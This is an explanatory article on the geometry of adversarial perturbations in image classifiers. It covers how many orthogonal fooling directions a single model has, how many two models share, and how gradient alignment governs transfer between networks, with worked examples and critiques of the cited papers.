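# How many dimensions of adversarial perturbation image classifiers have, and how many they share

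## Adversarial perturbations, transfer and the meanings of dimension

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that makes a machine-learning model misclassify it. The best-known cases involve image classifiers, which are neural networks that assign a picture a label such as "dog" or "7". A change too faint for a person to notice can make a classifier's correct answer wrong, and the altered picture often misleads other networks too, including ones the attacker can't access. A single picture usually has many such perturbations, in independent directions. Since about 2017, researchers have tried to count these directions, measure how many two networks share, and determine whether sharing more of them makes it easier to use one network to attack the other. Researchers have also tried for more than a decade to remove the weakness, but Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving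 adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, still describe neural networks as "nowhere near as robust as human vision".

### Images as points, perturbations as arrows

A digital image is a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel in each colour channel, so an image with n numbers is a point in a space with n axes. The handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard test collection, have 28 by 28 grey pixels, which gives 784 axes. The small colour photographs in CIFAR-10 have 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, which gives 3,072. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes, networks commonly take in pictures of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, which gives 150,528. Researchers usually scale every value to between 0 and 1, so the possible images fill a cube.

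A perturbation r is the vector from the original image x to the altered image x + r. The budget ε is the greatest length r may have, measured in a chosen norm. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. On CIFAR-10 the most common budget is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, or eight steps on a 256-level brightness scale. Changing all 3,072 values in an image by that amount gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, while changing only one value gives a length of 0.03. Perturbations with the same ℓ∞ length can therefore have very different ℓ2 lengths, so any count of adversarial directions holds only for the norm and budget used to obtain it.

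Neither norm is a good measure of what a person would notice, because a perturbation's direction matters at least as much as its length. Goodfellow's October 2016 lecture slides, *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training*, compare three perturbations with the same ℓ2 norm, 3.96. One turned the image into a real example of another class, one turned it into an image that belongs to no class, and a random one left its class unchanged.

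To find a good direction, an attacker uses the loss J, the quantity that training reduces, which is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. The input gradient g is the vector of derivatives of J with respect to each pixel value, and it points in the direction in which J rises fastest. If J were exactly linear near x, adding r would raise it by the dot product g·r, the sum of the products of matching entries. The best perturbation with ℓ2 norm at most ε would then be εg/‖g‖, which would raise the loss by ε‖g‖.

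Under an ℓ∞ budget, the best attack changes every pixel value by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its gradient entry. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced this as the fast gradient sign method and proposed an explanation of why it works. If the n gradient entries have average magnitude m, the loss rises by εmn. Since ε stays fixed as n grows, invisible changes to thousands of pixel values add up to a large effect. Both versions are called one-step attacks because they need only one gradient computation. Stronger attacks repeat smaller steps.

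The required loss increase γ is the amount the loss must rise at a given image before the label changes. Under a linear approximation of the loss, a perturbation that uses the full ℓ2 budget ε fools the model when the cosine of the angle between it and the loss gradient g is at least α = γ/(ε‖g‖), the required alignment. A larger gradient norm or a larger budget makes α smaller, so a perturbation can point further from the gradient and still fool the model.

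### Directions in a three-pixel image

Suppose an image has three grey pixels, the loss gradient is g = (2, 2, 1), which has length 3, the ℓ2 budget is 1, and fooling the model requires raising the loss by 2. These numbers make the arithmetic easy but are far too large for a real image. Brightening the first pixel, a = (1, 0, 0), raises the loss by 2 and fools the model, as does brightening the second, b = (0, 1, 0). Brightening the third, c = (0, 0, 1), raises the loss by only 1 and does not fool it.

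The arrows a and b are orthogonal, meaning that they are at right angles and their dot product is zero. Their span is the set of all arrows that can be made by stretching, reversing and adding them, which here is every change that leaves the third pixel unchanged. A set that is closed under those operations is a subspace, and its dimension is the number of mutually orthogonal directions needed to span it, which here is two.

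The arrow halfway between a and b, scaled to the budget, raises the loss by 2.83, more than either alone. But many other arrows in this plane do not fool the model, although much of the literature calls the plane the adversarial subspace. Brightening the first pixel and darkening the second by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged, because the two effects cancel. The arrow −a lowers the loss by 2 and raises the model's confidence in the right answer, and the zero arrow changes nothing. Every subspace contains zero and the reverse of each of its members, so the fooling directions cannot form one.

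As long as the loss is close to linear, adversarial perturbations form a cone around the gradient g. In the example, α is 2/3 and the cone contains every direction within about 48 degrees of g. Real losses curve, and where the loss curves upward on both sides of an image, a perturbation and its reverse may both succeed. Reversing a perturbation therefore usually, but not always, undoes its effect. The term "adversarial cone" comes from *The Odds are Odd* (2019), a paper on detecting adversarial inputs, which conjectures that the set around the best perturbations has this shape. When a paper reports a k-dimensional adversarial subspace at an image, the safest interpretation is that k mutually orthogonal directions lie inside the cone.

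### Source, target and transfer rate

An attacker who cannot inspect a network can train another one for the same task, compute perturbations on it, and try them on the original network. The model used to compute a perturbation is called the source model, and the model the attacker then tries it on is the target model. Recent papers often call these the "surrogate" and the "victim". A perturbation transfers if it fools both models.

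In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) counted a perturbed image only if both the source and target models had classified the original correctly and the perturbation fooled the source. The transfer rate is the share of these images that also fool the target. (Their appendix calls this figure the target's accuracy, but the way they use it makes sense only as an error rate.) Without the condition on the target, an attack that did nothing would be credited with every image the target already misclassified. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) keeps that condition for the same reason. Perturbations that don't fool the source are excluded because they are no evidence about what the two models have in common.

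In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a review of more than a hundred attacks, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) report unfiltered transfer rates, which divide the target's errors by the number of all perturbed images, whether or not the source misclassified them. They computed one-step sign perturbations for 1,000 images on ResNet-50, a common convolutional network. ResNet-50 misclassified 49.2% of the perturbed images, while VGG-16, an older network that was not used to compute the perturbations, misclassified 54.6%. At least 54 of VGG-16's errors must therefore be on images that ResNet-50 still classified correctly. An unfiltered rate is a good measure of how often the target will fail, but not of how many directions two models share, and filtered and unfiltered rates from different papers should not be compared.

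### How the question arose

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest perturbation that would make a network assign an image a chosen wrong label, and on the networks they studied they always found one that was hard to see.

They also found that the perturbations transferred between networks, which surprised them more. They split the MNIST training images into two halves, trained networks on each, and perturbed test images just enough to make a network trained on the first half misclassify them. A network with different layer sizes but the same training images then misclassified 26.2% of the perturbed images. One with the same layer sizes but trained on the other half misclassified 5.9%, compared with 2.4% under random noise of similar size. Transfer depended heavily on the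 size of the perturbations. When they enlarged the perturbations to an average ℓ2 length of about 2.8, the error of the network trained on the other half rose to 43%, while noise of that size still produced only 2.7%.

Szegedy and colleagues tentatively suggested that adversarial inputs lie in improbable "pockets", scattered through the space as the rational numbers are among the reals: one lies close to every image, yet random sampling almost never hits one. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues objected that this doesn't readily explain why a second network, with other weights and other training data, should misclassify the same isolated points. They moved away from an image along the fast-gradient-sign direction, recorded the model's output at each distance, and found that the misclassified points formed unbroken stretches. They argued that a perturbation needs only a positive dot product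 with the gradient and enough length. Adversarial inputs should therefore fill broad regions, which makes it much more likely that two networks will misclassify the same input.

To explain transfer, they proposed that networks trained on the same task all come to resemble the same linear classifier, and so have similar gradients. They tested this on images that misled both a deep network and a simpler model. Softmax regression, which is linear, chose the same wrong label as the deep network in 84.6% of such cases, and a strongly non-linear model did so in 54.3%. These results support the proposal but don't settle it. The evidence for broad regions was weaker, because testing points along one line can show that a region is unbroken along that line but not how wide it is.

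David Warde-Farley and Ian Goodfellow extended the analysis from lines to planes in *Adversarial Perturbations of Deep Neural Networks* (2016). They drew "church window" plots, coloured maps of the labels a model gives across a flat slice through the space around an image. One axis of the slice follows an adversarial direction and the other is perpendicular to it, according to *DeepAdversaries* (2021), a later paper on classifying galaxies. In his 2016 slides, Goodfellow put such maps next to maps of random slices and remarked that adversarial examples are not noise. Tramèr and colleagues cite Warde-Farley and Goodfellow for the finding that the adversarial region is at least two-dimensional, though a flat map could hardly have revealed more than two dimensions.

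In 2017, Tramèr and colleagues studied how large the adversarial region is. They built sets of orthogonal perturbations with a method they called the gradient-aligned adversarial subspace (GAAS), tested each perturbation on a second model, and found about 25 shared dimensions for one pair of MNIST networks. They inferred that the higher the dimension of two models' adversarial subspaces, the more likely the subspaces are to intersect and the more likely an attack is to transfer. But size alone would not make the subspaces overlap. Two planes placed at random in a 784-dimensional space meet only at the zero perturbation, so something must also align the two models' directions.

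### Four quantities called dimension

Later work has used the word "dimension" for at least four different things.

Tramèr and colleagues wanted to find the adversarial dimension k, which is defined for a single image. It is the largest number of mutually orthogonal perturbations, all within the budget, that each fool the model at that image. In the three-pixel example, k is 2. The shared dimension is defined the same way, except that each perturbation must fool both of two models.

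Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, use "dimension" to mean the size of the subspace the attacker is confined to. An attacker who can alter only 50 of a model's 500 input values works in a subspace of dimension 50. Here the experimenter picks the dimension in advance and measures how often the attack succeeds. Success also depends on which subspace is used. In the three-pixel image, an attacker who can change only the first pixel succeeds and one who can change only the third fails, though both subspaces have one dimension.

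A third meaning of "dimension" is the number of directions needed to describe a collection of perturbations pooled from many images. The usual tool is the singular value decomposition, which finds orthogonal directions and orders them by how much of the collection's total squared length lies along each. For example, suppose three different three-pixel images yield the perturbations (2, 1, 0), (1, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 0.1). The decomposition returns the direction (1, 1, 0) with a singular value of 3, then (1, −1, 0) with 1, then (0, 0, 1) with 0.1. The rank, which is the number of singular values above zero, is three. But the shares of squared length are proportional to the squares of the singular values, 9, 1 and 0.01, so the first direction accounts for about 90% of the total and the first two for nearly all of it. A published "rank" of this kind therefore often depends on the cutoff chosen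 for leaving out small singular values.

Pooled rank can be much lower or much higher than the adversarial dimension at each image. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) defines a universal perturbation as a single small perturbation that fools a model on most natural images. If an attacker used the same perturbation on every image, the pool would have rank one, even if each image had dozens of other fooling directions. If a thousand images each had only one fooling direction, and those directions were all orthogonal, the pooled rank would be a thousand.

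Finally, Salvatore and colleagues study the whole region of images that a model assigns to a class. For example, the region could contain every possible image that a network labels "cat" with a probability above 0.9, including noise that no person would call a cat. The intrinsic dimension of such a region is the number of independent coordinates needed to locate a point in it. A crumpled sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimension of two, although the room around it has three dimensions. This definition doesn't involve a starting image or a perturbation budget, so the region may extend far beyond the images that an attacker with a small ε could reach.

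## Theory: how many orthogonal directions can fool one model

If the loss is linear around an image, an exact formula gives the adversarial dimension k from the budget ε, the length of the input gradient g and the required loss increase γ. k can't exceed the number of pixel values. Tramèr and colleagues proved this in 2017 as Lemma 1 of their paper, and their proof also shows how to construct the gradient-aligned adversarial subspace (GAAS).

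### The formula

Under a linear loss, a perturbation that uses the whole ℓ2 budget fools the model if its cosine with g is at least the required alignment, α = γ/(ε‖g‖). According to Lemma 1, the largest possible number of mutually orthogonal perturbations that meet this condition, at an image with d pixel values, is

k = min(⌊1/α²⌋, d),

where the half-brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. An α of 0.2 gives 25 directions. An α of 0.15 gives 44, because 1/0.0225 is 44.4. Doubling the budget halves α and so quadruples 1/α², which turns 25 directions into 100. In the three-pixel image of the previous section α was 2/3, so 1/α² is 2.25 and k is 2, the same as the count by hand. If α is above 1, nothing within the budget fools the model.

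The formula can also be stated in terms of distance. The shortest perturbation that fools a linear model points along the gradient and has length γ/‖g‖. So 1/α is the budget divided by this shortest length, and k is the square of that ratio, rounded down. For example, a budget equal to the shortest length allows one direction, and a budget five times as large allows 25 orthogonal directions.

### The proof

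The upper bound follows from Pythagoras's theorem in many dimensions. For any set of mutually orthogonal unit vectors, the squared lengths of g's projections onto them add up to at most ‖g‖². The projection of g onto each direction that fools the model must have length at least α‖g‖, so its square is at least α²‖g‖². If there are k such directions, then kα²‖g‖² ≤ ‖g‖², so k is at most 1/α². Allowing perturbations shorter than ε doesn't raise this bound, since they need an even higher cosine. k also can't exceed d, the number of dimensions of the space.

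To reach the bound, the attacker has to divide the gradient's squared length equally among the directions, so that none gets more than it needs. The attacker can start with k of the pixel axes and a vector z whose entries are 1/√k on those axes and 0 elsewhere, so that z makes the same angle with each of them. Rotating the space until z points along the gradient g preserves lengths and angles, so the k axes are still orthogonal, and each now has a cosine of 1/√k with g. Since k is at most 1/α², that cosine is at least α. Scaling the rotated axes to length ε gives the perturbations.

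Suppose, for example, that an image has four pixels, the gradient is g = (4, 2, 2, 1), which has length 5, the budget is 1, and fooling the model requires raising the loss by 2.5. Then α is 0.5 and k should be 4. Changing one pixel at a time doesn't get there: the four pixels raise the loss by 4, 2, 2 and 1, so only the first succeeds, with more than it needs. But these four directions all work:

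- r₁ = (0.1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.9)
- r₂ = (0.3, 0.9, −0.1, −0.3)
- r₃ = (0.3, −0.1, 0.9, −0.3)
- r₄ = (0.9, −0.3, −0.3, 0.1)

Each of the four directions has length 1, any two have a dot product of zero, and each raises the loss by exactly 2.5. The squares of these increases sum to 4 × 2.5² = 25, which equals ‖g‖², so a fifth direction orthogonal to the other four would not raise the loss, even if the image had more pixels.

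When k is large, each of these directions is mostly orthogonal to the gradient g. With k = 25, a unit vector in the set has a component of 0.2 along g and a component of about 0.98 at right angles to it. The second component makes the 25 vectors orthogonal to one another but wouldn't change a linear loss on its own. The attacker can choose these orthogonal components almost freely, because rotating the whole set around g gives another set that works equally well. So k measures how small the component along the gradient can get before the attack fails.

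This explains how a model can have dozens of adversarial directions and still withstand random noise. In the 784-dimensional space of MNIST images, the cosine between a random direction and the gradient is typically about ±1/28, or ±0.036. If α is 0.15, there are 44 orthogonal adversarial directions, yet only about one random direction in 80,000 is close enough to the gradient to fool the model. When α falls to 1/28, the formula gives its maximum of 784 directions, and about one random direction in six would fool the model.

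### An inverted fraction in the 2017 paper

Where the 2017 paper applies Lemma 1 to a model's loss, it prints α as ε‖g‖/γ, which is the correct value upside down. In the four-pixel example this would make α equal to 2, outside the range from 0 to 1 that the lemma assumes. The paper's informal explanation is reversed too. It describes the number of directions as proportional to γ and inversely proportional to ε, when in fact the number falls with the square of γ and grows with the square of ε. (It also describes the number as inversely proportional to the smoothness of the loss. That part has the right direction, if a smooth loss means one with a small gradient.)

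Neither slip affects the lemma or its proof, which take α as given. The slips also can't have inflated the paper's measured counts, because Tramèr and colleagues tried each perturbation on the network and counted only those that fooled it. In *D4*, a 2022 paper on detecting AI-generated images, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues restate the bound correctly as ε²‖g‖²/γ², rounded down and capped at d, and then extend it to several models.

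### Budgets that limit each pixel

Lemma 1 holds for the ℓ2 norm, and Tramèr and colleagues left the ℓ∞ case as an open problem. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) gave a construction for the ℓ∞ case in an appendix.

Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the fast gradient sign attack is the single perturbation that raises a linear loss the most. The increase is ε‖g‖₁, where g is the gradient and ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The problem is to find k orthogonal perturbations that each achieve as much of this increase as possible.

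A simple solution is to cut the image into k chunks of d/k pixel values. The first perturbation changes only the first chunk, by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign, the second changes only the second chunk, and so on. These perturbations are orthogonal because no two change the same pixel, but each achieves on average only 1/k of the full increase. Applying the projection argument to the gradient's signs instead of the gradient shows that k orthogonal perturbations, each changing every pixel by ε, can all have a cosine of up to 1/√k with the sign vector. The chunks therefore fall short by a factor of √k. With k = 16, each achieves a sixteenth of the full increase, when a quarter is possible, because it leaves 15 of every 16 pixels unchanged although the norm would allow it to change them all.

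To use every pixel and stay orthogonal, each perturbation has to follow the gradient's sign at some pixels and go against it at others. Regular Hadamard matrices provide suitable patterns. A Hadamard matrix is a square table of +1s and −1s whose rows are mutually orthogonal. The construction uses regular ones, whose k rows all add up to √k. These are the rows of one of order 4:

- (+1, +1, +1, −1)
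- (+1, +1, −1, +1)
- (+1, −1, +1, +1)
- (−1, +1, +1, +1)

Each row of the order-4 matrix sums to 2, and any two rows match in two places and differ in two. To make four perturbations, the attacker repeats each row until it fills the image, multiplies it entry by entry with the signs of the gradient, and scales it to ε. Each perturbation then matches the gradient's sign at three quarters of the pixels and opposes it at the rest, for a net agreement of 1/2, or 1/√4. At order 100, each perturbation matches the sign at 55% of the pixels and opposes it at 45%, for a net agreement of 1/10.

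Agreement in sign doesn't guarantee an increase in loss, because some pixels matter more than others. Take the gradient (4, 2, 2, 1) again, with an ℓ∞ budget of 1. The four rows raise the loss by 7, 5, 5 and 1. The average is 4.5, half of ‖g‖₁ as intended, but the last row adds only 1 because it opposes the gradient at the most important pixel. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues therefore assign the pattern to the pixels in random order, which makes the expected increase ε‖g‖₁/√k for every perturbation. In a real image each row repeats many times, so the increases should usually be close to this value, but individual perturbations can still fall below it.

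Setting the expected increase equal to γ gives k = ε²‖g‖₁²/γ². Hooda and colleagues state a more general form of this formula, for several models, as the ℓ∞ counterpart of Lemma 1, and describe it as tight. The Hadamard construction achieves this number of directions on average, but other sets can contain more when the gradient's entries differ in size. For example, if the gradient is (1, 0, 0, 0) and ε and γ are both 1, the formula gives one direction. Yet (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, 1, −1, −1), (1, −1, 1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1) are orthogonal, stay within the budget, and each raise the loss by 1. Lemma 1 can be used to derive a valid upper bound. A perturbation that changes d values by at most ε each has an ℓ2 length of at most ε√d, so k is at most ε²d‖g‖²/γ², which is 4 in this example. The two formulas agree only if all the gradient's entries have the same size.

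The construction also works only for certain values of k. The order of a regular Hadamard matrix above order 1 must be an even square, so an experimenter can test 36 directions or 64, but no number in between. Mathematicians don't know whether such a matrix exists for every even square. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues used known matrices of orders 4, 16, 36, 64 and 100. They suggest that other combinatorial designs might fill the gaps, with weaker alignment.

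### Other ways to find orthogonal directions

Before settling on GAAS, Tramèr and colleagues tried other methods, and the reasons these did worse say something about the problem.

One approach used a second-order approximation of the loss, which adds a term for curvature, to find the perturbation r that maximises g·r + ½rᵀHr. Here g is the gradient of the loss and H is the Hessian, the matrix of its second derivatives. After finding the best perturbation r₁, they projected g and H onto the space orthogonal to r₁ and solved the problem again. They first had to replace the network's rectified linear units (ReLUs) with smooth units. Most image classifiers use ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The class scores of such a network are piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are zero wherever they exist. The loss itself still curves a little, because the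 step from scores to probabilities isn't linear. Even with smooth units, the curvature was small, and r₁ was almost parallel to the gradient.

The method found only one direction per image because the first one left no increase in loss for a second. In the four-pixel ℓ2 example, the perturbation along (4, 2, 2, 1) raises the loss by 5, twice the required amount, and every direction orthogonal to it leaves the loss unchanged. Starting with the best direction is therefore the worst way to find many, unless curvature makes some of the others work too.

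Another method avoids approximation by searching only a region where the network is exactly linear. *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues, 2016) uses the fact that every image lies in a region within which each ReLU stays either on or off. The class scores are linear throughout this region, which is convex and has flat walls where some ReLU would switch. Finding the smallest change within the region that lifts the second-ranked class to the top is therefore a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently.

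Tramèr and colleagues turned this into a search for several directions. They solved the program for r₁, added the constraint r·r₁ = 0, solved it again for r₂, and continued until no solution was left. (Their paper prints one constraint backwards, so that the wrong class must score below the correct one. The paper by Bastani and colleagues has the inequality in the intended direction.) Every solution and every weighted average of solutions is certain to fool the model, because the constraints define a convex set. Tramèr and colleagues also describe every full-budget perturbation in the span of the solutions as adversarial. This can't hold in general, because the span also contains −r₁, which pushes the scores of the two classes further apart.

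The method is exact only within the linear region, which may end before the label changes. For one of the MNIST networks, with an ℓ2 budget of 5, the program had no solution for any image tested, although the fast gradient sign method fooled the network every time. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) describes a partial remedy for the search for a single perturbation, which is to cross the nearest wall, compute the linear scores on the other side, solve again there, and repeat for up to five neighbouring regions. Searching for directions one after another also brings back the earlier difficulty. If r₁ is parallel to the gradient of the difference between the two scores, no second solution exists in the region. On the network where the method worked, it found between two and three directions per image on average.

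The third alternative suits data without a continuous scale. DREBIN is a collection of Android apps, which the researchers' models classified as malware or harmless using 1,000 yes-or-no features. The rotated directions of GAAS don't work there because each feature is either present or absent. The researchers instead adapted the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, which *The Limitations of Deep Learning* (2015) introduced. As the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) explains, this attack computes the derivative of every class score with respect to every input feature. It combines these derivatives into a saliency score for each feature, which shows how much changing that feature would help the attack. It then changes the most salient feature, recomputes everything, and repeats.

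Tramèr and colleagues computed the scores only once, then sorted the most salient features into k bins of at most B features each. They added each feature in turn to the bin with the lowest total score among those that still had room. Changing all the features in one bin is one perturbation. The bins end up with roughly equal totals, for the same reason that GAAS divides the gradient equally. They repeated the procedure for several values of k to see how many of these perturbations could succeed.

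These bins resemble the chunks used under the ℓ∞ norm, but they don't waste budget as those did. A yes-or-no feature of a given app can change in only one way, so two perturbations that share a feature always have a positive dot product. Orthogonal perturbations therefore can't overlap. The method's weakness is that it calculates saliency only once. If two features matter only in combination, adding their separate scores will give the wrong total for the bin.

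### Limits of the linear argument

GAAS uses only the gradient at the original image and assumes that the loss keeps rising at the same rate up to the edge of the budget. But a ReLU network is linear only within each of its regions, and according to *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022), a network with N hidden units can have on the order of 2^N regions. A full-budget perturbation may cross many of them, and the gradient can differ in each.

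A large gradient therefore makes k in the formula large, but it doesn't prove that any adversarial perturbation exists, because the loss could rise steeply at first and level off before the label changes. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) studies a simple setting in which all the training images lie in a flat subspace. The trained network has a large gradient at right angles to that subspace, but even here the paper needs a separate proof that following the gradient changes the label.

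Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues found that the gradient's length can be misleading. They compared an ordinary ImageNet network, Inception v3, with a copy that Kurakin and others had earlier trained to resist one-step attacks. The resistant copy had a longer gradient on average, 0.17 against 0.10, so for equal γ and ε the formula would give it nearly three times as many adversarial directions. But its loss curved sharply near the images. The cosine between the perturbations from a one-step and a multi-step attack, which would be 1 if the loss were linear, was 0.02 for the resistant copy and 0.13 for the ordinary network. A linear approximation can still be good enough for coarser decisions. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) uses one, computed at the original image, to choose which wrong class to target.

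The formula also requires γ, which nobody knows in advance for a given image. Tramèr and colleagues built a set of perturbations for each of several values of γ, tried them all on the network, and kept the value that gave the most successes. Under the linear approximation, every perturbation in a set raises the loss by the same amount, so they should all succeed or all fail. If only some succeed, either the loss is curved or the increase needed to change the label depends on the direction, which can happen with more than two classes.

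A GAAS count is in principle a lower bound on the true adversarial dimension, because each counted perturbation was tested and fooled the network, and a curved loss may allow further orthogonal directions that the construction never tries. Tramèr and colleagues weaken this guarantee somewhat by clipping perturbed pixel values to the range from 0 to 1. More than 80% of the pixels in an average MNIST image are already at 0 or 1, so clipping can cancel many of the changes, and the remaining perturbations may not be exactly orthogonal.

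Even where the loss is perfectly linear, k depends on the perturbation budget and the image as well as the model. Halving the budget from 5 to 2.5 would reduce k from 44 to 11, and two images with different margins have different values of k at the same budget. k also doesn't count independent weaknesses. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* points out that the gradients of a two-class linear classifier span only one dimension, because they lie along the same line at every image. Lemma 1 still gives this classifier 25 adversarial directions wherever α is 0.2, but each of them raises the loss only through its component along that line.

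A low-dimensional subspace can therefore carry most of an attack's effect even if k is large. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) identifies the seven directions in a 784-dimensional space to which a network responds most strongly. Removing each perturbation's component in their span eliminated about two thirds of the adversarial effect, while removing its component in a random seven-dimensional subspace eliminated almost none.

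## Theory: how many of those directions two models can share

The perturbations that fool a model form a cone, and wide cones overlap so easily that the harder problem for an attacker is finding the overlap. Tramèr and colleagues argue that larger adversarial subspaces are more likely to intersect. Taken literally, that argument fails, because random subspaces of the size they measured don't intersect.

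### Random subspaces and random cones

Two random subspaces of dimensions a and b in a d-dimensional space almost surely share no direction unless a + b is greater than d. For one MNIST network, Tramèr and colleagues found about 44 orthogonal adversarial directions per image. MNIST's input space has 784 dimensions, far more than 44 + 44, so two random subspaces of that size almost surely share no direction. They don't come close to sharing one either, since the smallest angle between a direction in one and a direction in the other is typically more than 60 degrees. Two subspaces of equal size must share a direction only if each has at least 393 dimensions.

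With a required alignment α of 0.15, which corresponds to 44 directions, the adversarial cone contains every direction within 81 degrees of the gradient. Only about one random direction in 80,000 falls inside, because in 784 dimensions nearly all directions are within a few degrees of a right angle to the gradient. But two models with cones this wide share some adversarial directions even if their gradients are at right angles, because the direction halfway between the gradients is 45 degrees from each, well inside both cones.

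In *Living on the edge*, Amelunxen, Lotz and colleagues (2013) proved a general rule for when two convex cones share a direction if one of them is randomly oriented. The rule uses each cone's statistical dimension, which is d times the average squared length of a random unit vector after it is projected onto the nearest point of the cone. For a subspace, this is the ordinary dimension. The cones almost certainly share a direction when their statistical dimensions add up to well over d, and almost certainly don't when the total is well under d. The transition covers a range of totals proportional to √d.

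A circular cone has a statistical dimension of about d times the squared sine of its half-angle, or d(1 − α²) here. For α = 0.15 and d = 784, this is about 765. Two such cones total about 1,530, so by the theorem they overlap with probability above 99.9%. The total reaches d when α² is 1/2, so random cones begin to overlap once each model has an adversarial dimension of 2.

The same cone therefore has a dimension of 44 by one definition and 765 by another. The first is the number of mutually orthogonal directions that fit inside the cone. The second reflects how close the cone comes to a typical random direction, which here lies outside the cone but within about nine degrees of its edge. Overlap depends on the second, so Tramèr and colleagues were right that larger adversarial regions are more likely to intersect. But regions as large as theirs are nearly certain to intersect even when the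 models are unrelated, so intersection can't explain why some attacks transfer and others fail.

### Three relations between dimension, alignment and transfer

The gradient cosine c, the cosine of the angle between two models' input gradients at the same image, helps explain this. The three relations below follow from the linear approximation, assuming an ℓ2 budget and an image with more pixel values than directions to fit. The target has gradient g_t, required loss increase γ_t and required alignment α_t. Its adversarial dimension before rounding is k_t = 1/α_t².

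A one-step attack moves the image a distance ε along the source's gradient, which raises the target's loss by εc‖g_t‖. The attack therefore fools the target when

c ≥ α_t = 1/√k_t.

A target with 25 dimensions requires a cosine of 0.2, and one with 100 requires 0.1. For MNIST images, chance alignment gives a cosine of about ±0.036, which would be enough only if the sign were right and the target had nearly the maximum of 784 dimensions.

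The second relation gives the shared dimension. The rule that k is the squared ratio of the budget to the shortest successful perturbation also holds for two models, if one uses the shortest perturbation that fools both. To see why, take k orthogonal perturbations of length ε that each fool both models, and average them. The average has length ε/√k, and because the losses are linear it still fools both models. It can't be shorter than the shortest perturbation that does so, which limits k. An attacker who knows both models can reach the limit by building a GAAS set around that shortest perturbation and keeping everything else in the set orthogonal to both gradients. If the two models have equal gradient norms and equal thresholds, the shortest perturbation points halfway between the gradients, and the shared dimension is

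⌊(1 + c)/(2α²)⌋.

Models with identical gradients share all their directions, and models with orthogonal gradients still share half as many as each has alone.

The third relation is for an attacker who builds a GAAS set of k directions on the source alone. Each has a cosine of 1/√k with the source's gradient. Their components at right angles to that gradient cancel when added up over the whole set, so their average cosine with the target's gradient is c/√k. For positive c, this average reaches α_t when

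k ≤ c²k_t.

The directions scatter around the average, so at this limit roughly half of them fool the target. With k = 1 the condition is the same as for the one-step attack.

Suppose that two MNIST networks each have α = 0.15, which gives each 44 directions, and that their gradients have a cosine of 0.5. The one-step attack transfers easily, since 0.5 is more than three times the required 0.15. The shared dimension is 1.5/0.045, or 33 after rounding down. But an attacker can build a set of at most 0.25 × 44.4, or 11, directions on the source and still expect it to transfer on average. If the attacker builds all 44, the directions have an average cosine of 0.075 with the target's gradient. With random orientation, the individual cosines vary around that average by about 0.03, so fewer than one in a hundred would reach 0.15.

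| Gradient cosine c | One-step attack transfers | Shared directions that exist | Largest source-built set that transfers on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | 22 | 0 |
| 0.1 | no | 24 | 0 |
| 0.2 | yes | 26 | 1 |
| 0.5 | yes | 33 | 11 |
| 0.9 | yes | 42 | 36 |
| 1 | yes | 44 | 44 |

As c increases from 0 to 1, the number of shared directions only doubles, but the number an attacker can find from the source model goes from none to all of them. A large shared dimension is therefore weak evidence that attacks will transfer.

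Tramèr and colleagues built a case close to the table's first row. They trained a linear and a quadratic classifier to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST. One-step perturbations of ℓ2 length 4 transferred between the two more than 60% of the time. They then altered two central pixels in every image so that the pixels had opposite signs in 3s and equal signs in 7s. Only the quadratic classifier can use this clue, because it can multiply the two values. Both classifiers remained easy to fool, the quadratic one by flipping the two pixels' signs, but perturbations that fooled one didn't fool the other. The sum of the two perturbations fooled both, so shared perturbations did exist.

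The third relation also makes their main result look surprising. About 25 of the 44 directions they built on one MNIST network also fooled a second. If the two networks were equally fragile at every image, more than half of the directions could transfer only if their gradients were almost identical. More likely, the second network was easier to fool at many images, or the losses curved.

### More dimensions or a weaker target

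Since k_t equals ε²‖g_t‖²/γ_t², the target's dimension grows with the budget and the length of its gradient, and falls as the image's margin grows. The same three quantities determine how easily an attacker can fool the target directly, so in this model, having more adversarial dimensions is the same as being weaker. Doubling the budget quadruples both models' dimensions and the number they share, and makes transfer easier, without changing either network.

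If attacks transfer better to models with more adversarial dimensions, the reason may be only that those models are easier to fool. To test whether gradient alignment matters separately, an experimenter would need to compare target models that are equally easy to fool directly but whose gradients have different cosines with the source model's.

The gradient cosine between two models is the same whichever one is attacked, so under the first relation, any asymmetry in transfer comes from their different dimensions. *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization* (Adam, Smirnov and colleagues, 2019) similarly treats the angle between gradients as fundamental to transfer, and uses differences in gradient norms to explain why attacks between two models of the same architecture may work better one way than the other. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending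 Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) tested attacks made on one arrangement of a defence on its other arrangements, and found that the gradient cosine predicted transfer almost perfectly. The arrangements probably differed little in fragility, because they were all versions of one defence.

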